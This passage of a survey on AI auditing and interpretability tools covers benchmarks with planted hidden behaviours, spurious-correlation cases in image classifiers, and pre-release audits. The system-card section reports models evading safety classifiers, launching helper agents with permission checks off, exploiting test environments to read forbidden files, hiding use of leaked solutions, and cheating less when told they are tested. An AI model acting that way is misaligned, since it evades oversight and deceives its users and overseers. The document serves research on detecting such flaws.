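*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests tools in a setting where the right answer is known exactly. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of those pieces. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently describe a false rule.

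An agent sees ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool on them, then predicts the model's other decisions. When the model's own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a method that traces connections through the model gave no reliable benefit.

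Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores depend on. Gradient scores were higher for the pieces of information that determined the decision. The other tools' output mostly reflected which pieces of information were present and their values, whether or not the model used them. The agent could already see those pieces and values in the prompt.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. If I is the information that the tool adds about the model's answer, beyond what the agent already has, then

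gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the model's own explanation is already complete and truthful, the tool cannot improve accuracy at all. An audit tool therefore needs to be compared with simply asking the model, as AuditBench does by letting every agent chat with it.

Gradients may do well on Pando partly because each decision depends on a few labeled inputs, which are what an attribution method scores. A tendency to flatter users doesn't depend on such a list of inputs. Even so, Pando's results are a reason to include old attribution methods in comparisons of language-model tools, and none of AuditBench's 13 setups includes one.

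### Dependence on the audited models

The ranking of tools also depends on how researchers build the flawed models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks, such as steering talk about food toward Italian dishes. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it on these models.

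Szablewski and colleagues found that most tools did much better with some training methods than with others, so a tool's lead on models trained in one way may disappear on others. The easiest method to detect varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

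Planted behaviors can also be weaker than intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which have 14 billion parameters. Only seven showed their planted behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model. If a model rarely shows its behavior, a failed audit is weak evidence against the tool. The main AuditBench results, however, come from the larger models, which showed their behaviors more often than the untrained model did.

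AuditBench's developers later discovered that about 11% of the examples used for the stronger concealment training wrongly ended with a message from the user. As a result, many of the models sometimes continued past their own answers and invented the user's reply. The developers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, which is one reason the current figures differ from earlier ones.

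### Stronger investigators

Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent would probably use its tools more persistently and form better hypotheses. It might also succeed more often with chat alone, which would leave less for the tools to add. No one appears to have published a complete rerun of AuditBench with a much stronger investigator, so it is unclear whether the tools would rank in the same order.

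Results from other tests are mixed. With Sonnet 4.6, NLAs improved results in the auditing game, but SAEs didn't. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs didn't improve its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help either. The tools did affect the predictions, but misleading output canceled out the useful output. A more capable agent may therefore make fuller use of the tools and still be misled by noise. However, the agent couldn't experiment on the model in this test, whereas an auditor who can experiment could use even a noisy tool to decide what to test next.

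Newer investigator models may also have been trained on descriptions of the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it lacked information about the original auditing game. AuditBench's 14 behaviors are public, and an agent that had memorized the list could name ten of them without investigating and succeed 71% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. A fair rerun with a current model would need new hidden behaviors.

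## Flaws that nobody planted

AuditBench and the human auditing games used flaws that researchers had planted in the models. Developers also need to find flaws that a model picked up by accident, and explanation methods have exposed some of these. Such cases are hard to score because nobody has a list of all the flaws a search should have found.

### A copyright tag on horse photos

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC, a widely used photo benchmark. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarizes small patterns in a photo and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two classifiers recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

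The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which several of them had helped develop. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag.

The researchers confirmed the flaw by editing photos. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labeled it "horse".

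Experts first found the tag by reading heatmaps one at a time. The researchers then tried SpRAy, their method for clustering heatmaps, on the same photos. It sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright photos, and tags in wide photos. SpRAy had no information about the tag, but the researchers already knew what to look for in the groups.

Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a new flaw in the network that had looked sound. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photos by repeating the pixels at the edges. Photos of airplanes usually have sky at the edges, and the network had learned to treat smooth blue padding as a sign of an airplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

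A simpler check could probably have caught the tag, since looking at 20 random horse photos gave a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Lapuschkin and colleagues take the fact that it went unnoticed for almost a decade as evidence that people need methods like LRP. It may instead show that few people looked at the photos, since a benchmark's users mostly compare scores. The padding is a better argument for heatmaps, because hardly anyone would think of it as part of the picture.

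Neither discovery appears to have relied on benchmark rankings, and the heatmaps that exposed the tag would have scored poorly on a localization benchmark. The choice of method can still matter. In the same study, a network learned to play Breakout by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks. LRP gave the tunnel more weight as training went on, while gradient heatmaps never highlighted it.

The researchers also used a kind of localization score to judge the classifiers instead of the heatmaps:

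context ratio = average relevance outside the object's box / average relevance inside it

The average covers only pixels with positive relevance. The older classifier recognized boats by the water and had a high ratio for them. It labeled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The network had low ratios for most classes and still had the padding flaw, so a low average doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

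Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones.

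A simple test revealed the problem before any heatmap did, when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. The researchers then looked for the cause with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, arrows that someone had drawn on the X-rays, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and these generators changed the letters and edges too.

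To confirm that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280. Only four of the random swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the letters can have a huge effect but don't show how much of the networks' accuracy depended on them.

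An engineer could have found some of these shortcuts without a model. When the researchers averaged all the images from each source, the averages showed different letters and borders. An engineer who read how the dataset was assembled would also have had reason to suspect shortcuts.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* takes this kind of check further, with detectors that each respond to a single possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a detector can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Heatmaps would struggle with these shortcuts, as they did with the blurred backgrounds. But someone has to think of a shortcut before building a detector for it, and the detectors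 test the data rather than a particular network.

The best argument for explanations in this case is that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in much the same way in both their datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could do well on the outside data and still be flawed.

The researchers preferred Expected Gradients to Integrated Gradients partly because earlier work, which two of them had co-written, measured its heatmaps as more accurate. They also cite a guarantee that such methods give importance to important pixels, but that claim is too strong given the impossibility theorem. Many methods could probably have highlighted bright letters in the corner of an X-ray anyway.

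### Two discovery methods from 2026

Some newer methods try to find a spurious correlation without anyone naming it first. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier relies on water to recognize waterbirds. A waterbird it misses still looks like a waterbird, so what's missing is probably the water, and a landbird it mistakes for a waterbird probably has water behind it.

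The method works as follows:

1. Cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class, and break the network's activations on them into a few recurring parts, called concepts.
2. For each mistake, use the gradient to move the activation toward the correct answer.
3. Check which concepts this step adds or removes.

A concept's score is

bias score = ½ × (net share of missed cases where the step adds it + net share of false alarms where the step removes it)

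For example, suppose the water concept is active in 10% of the missed waterbirds before the step and 80% after, and in 90% of the false alarms before and 30% after. The score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. The researchers treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a likely bias.

They tested the method on colored digits, on birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on photos of celebrities, where a classifier for blond hair also relies on gender. For birds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for other concepts. For celebrities, the correlation with gender was only 0.16, against 0.12 for other concepts. Suppressing the top concepts still raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points for birds and 10.4 for celebrities, so those concepts did affect the classifiers' decisions.

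But these correlations are well known in the field, and Vitry and colleagues chose their threshold using two of the same datasets. They showed that the method can recover known flaws, which is a weaker result than finding a new one.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, report associations in existing models that they hadn't specified in advance. They examined models that rank images by how well they match a text query. SPELUNKA captions every image in a collection, lists the things that the captions mention and compares how often each one appears:

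shift = share of top-ranked images with the feature − share of all images with it

For the query "person", one model ranked Asian women, Asian men and smiling people unusually high in a collection of face photos, with shifts of 19, 17 and 12 percentage points respectively. For the query "good", it ranked smiling faces higher.

The researchers checked 15 of these results, drawn from several models, on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction as before. By chance alone, at least 14 would match about once in 2,000 tries, though the 15 results aren't fully independent because the same feature can appear for several models.

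The captioning software may also make mistakes. If it mentions a feature in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of the images that don't, then

expected shift = (α − β) × true shift

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 20 points would appear as 14, which is too small but in the right direction. This assumes that the error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. A captioner that detects smiles more easily in the photos the model ranks highest could create a false shift. Parent and colleagues got similar results with other captioners, which makes this less likely.

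A shift also doesn't prove that the model responds to the smile itself, since smiling photos could differ in lighting or pose. But when the researchers removed the smile direction from the model's representation, the share of smiling faces for the query "good" went back to about its normal level, which is fairly good evidence that the model was responding to the smile.

SPELUNKA uses neither heatmaps nor the model's internals. It might have caught the copyright tag if the captioner had mentioned it. Neither of these methods produces a heatmap of a single prediction, so a ranking of attribution methods would not have led anyone to them.

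### Audits before a model's release

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's recent cards include findings from tools that read the model's internals, as well as the results of behavioral tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in behavioral tests to finish a user's task. Interpretability tools indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, and that it often treated a situation as a test or as graded work without mentioning this. Steering the model away from thoughts of a grader changed how it communicated in coding tasks, so those thoughts had at least some effect.

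Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator agent that used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that describes activations in words. The agent found signs that the model sometimes made something up while internally representing it as fabricated, or internally represented a user as having approved an action when the user hadn't. In one simulated conversation about emotional support, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded test. Anthropic concluded that none of the findings pointed to a significant misalignment problem.

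The agent read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. This was a sensible way to learn why the model had behaved badly, but it can't show whether the tool would find flaws that monitoring misses. NLA descriptions can also contain invented details, so a description of imagined approval suggests but doesn't prove that the model imagined it. But the agent also found cases where the model behaved well while internally representing the situation as a test, which its behavior alone would not have revealed.

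Anthropic found many of the more concrete problems without such tools:

- Monitoring of use inside the company caught the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks turned off.
- An outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to.
- In coding tasks where the solution was accidentally available, it used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

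The first kind of problem occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. This favors monitoring light enough to run on many completions over careful study of a few transcripts. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour test period in which interpretability, alignment and security staff ran about 12 assessments. These assessments missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged later, when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company.

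*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a finding Anthropic made with interpretability tools about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated judge concluded that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic's card for the model gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior.

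A behavioral experiment gives a rough answer for one case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But the experiment measures an effect on behavior directly, while the internal readings suggest how often the model treats a situation as a test when nobody announces one.

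### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a behavior in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that this can leave unusually clear evidence. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. For each one, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens:

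average difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

They translated this difference into words with methods like the logit lens. They also added the difference to the model's activations while the model was writing. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking then used recipe language when asked for a joke about a physicist.

An investigator agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject.

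| What the agent had | Questions it could ask the models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Results from activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent given activation differences did far better without asking any questions than the other agent did after asking 50. It still missed most of the details, so finding the subject was much easier than describing the flaw.

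Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts share a subject, so the model can improve by constantly representing that subject in its activations, even when it is irrelevant. When they replaced that part of the activations with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning texts. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the three models they tested.

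Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text removed enough of the trace that no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one model, even a small amount of unrelated text also weakened the false facts, so part of the drop in grades there may come from a weaker flaw rather than a better-hidden one.

Good results on planted behaviors may therefore overstate how well tools that read activations would work on a flaw from ordinary training. Poor results are harder to dismiss. Sparse autoencoders added little on AuditBench, even though its models also came from specialized fine-tuning, which may have left similar traces.

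Natural flaws can also be easier to find than planted ones. Unlike backdoor triggers, the cues behind natural flaws often appear in ordinary data, as the copyright tag did. In the COVID-19 data, the source of an X-ray matched its label perfectly, a stronger connection than many researchers plant. Those networks also relied on several shortcuts at once, so a search could succeed by finding any of them, whereas a test with one planted flaw has only one right answer. AuditBench's developers also trained their models not to confess, but accidental flaws can arise without such training.

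Other natural flaws look too reasonable to attract attention, such as relying on the water to recognize boats. Planted flaws can therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but they probably favor tools that compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

### The searches that nobody publishes

Discovering that a horse classifier relies on copyright tags makes for an interesting paper, but reading 500 heatmaps and finding nothing usually doesn't. A team that finds nothing also can't know whether it missed a flaw or the model was sound.

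Suppose 1,000 teams inspect their models with one attribution method, and 300 of the models have a serious flaw (invented figures). If the method exposes 10% of the flaws, 30 teams can report a success. A method that exposes 5% would produce the same 30 successes if twice as many teams used it. The number of published discoveries therefore doesn't show how often a method works. If a high benchmark rank makes a method popular, more discoveries will be published from its use even if it is no better at finding flaws.

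Researchers sometimes find missed flaws later. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the padding in their manual inspection and learned of it only when clustering exposed it. System cards reduce selective reporting somewhat, because a company that publishes one with every major model also reports audits that found little. But the company still chooses which findings to describe. To measure a real success rate, researchers would have to announce a set of models and a search procedure in advance, publish every result, and keep checking the same models for flaws that the search had missed.
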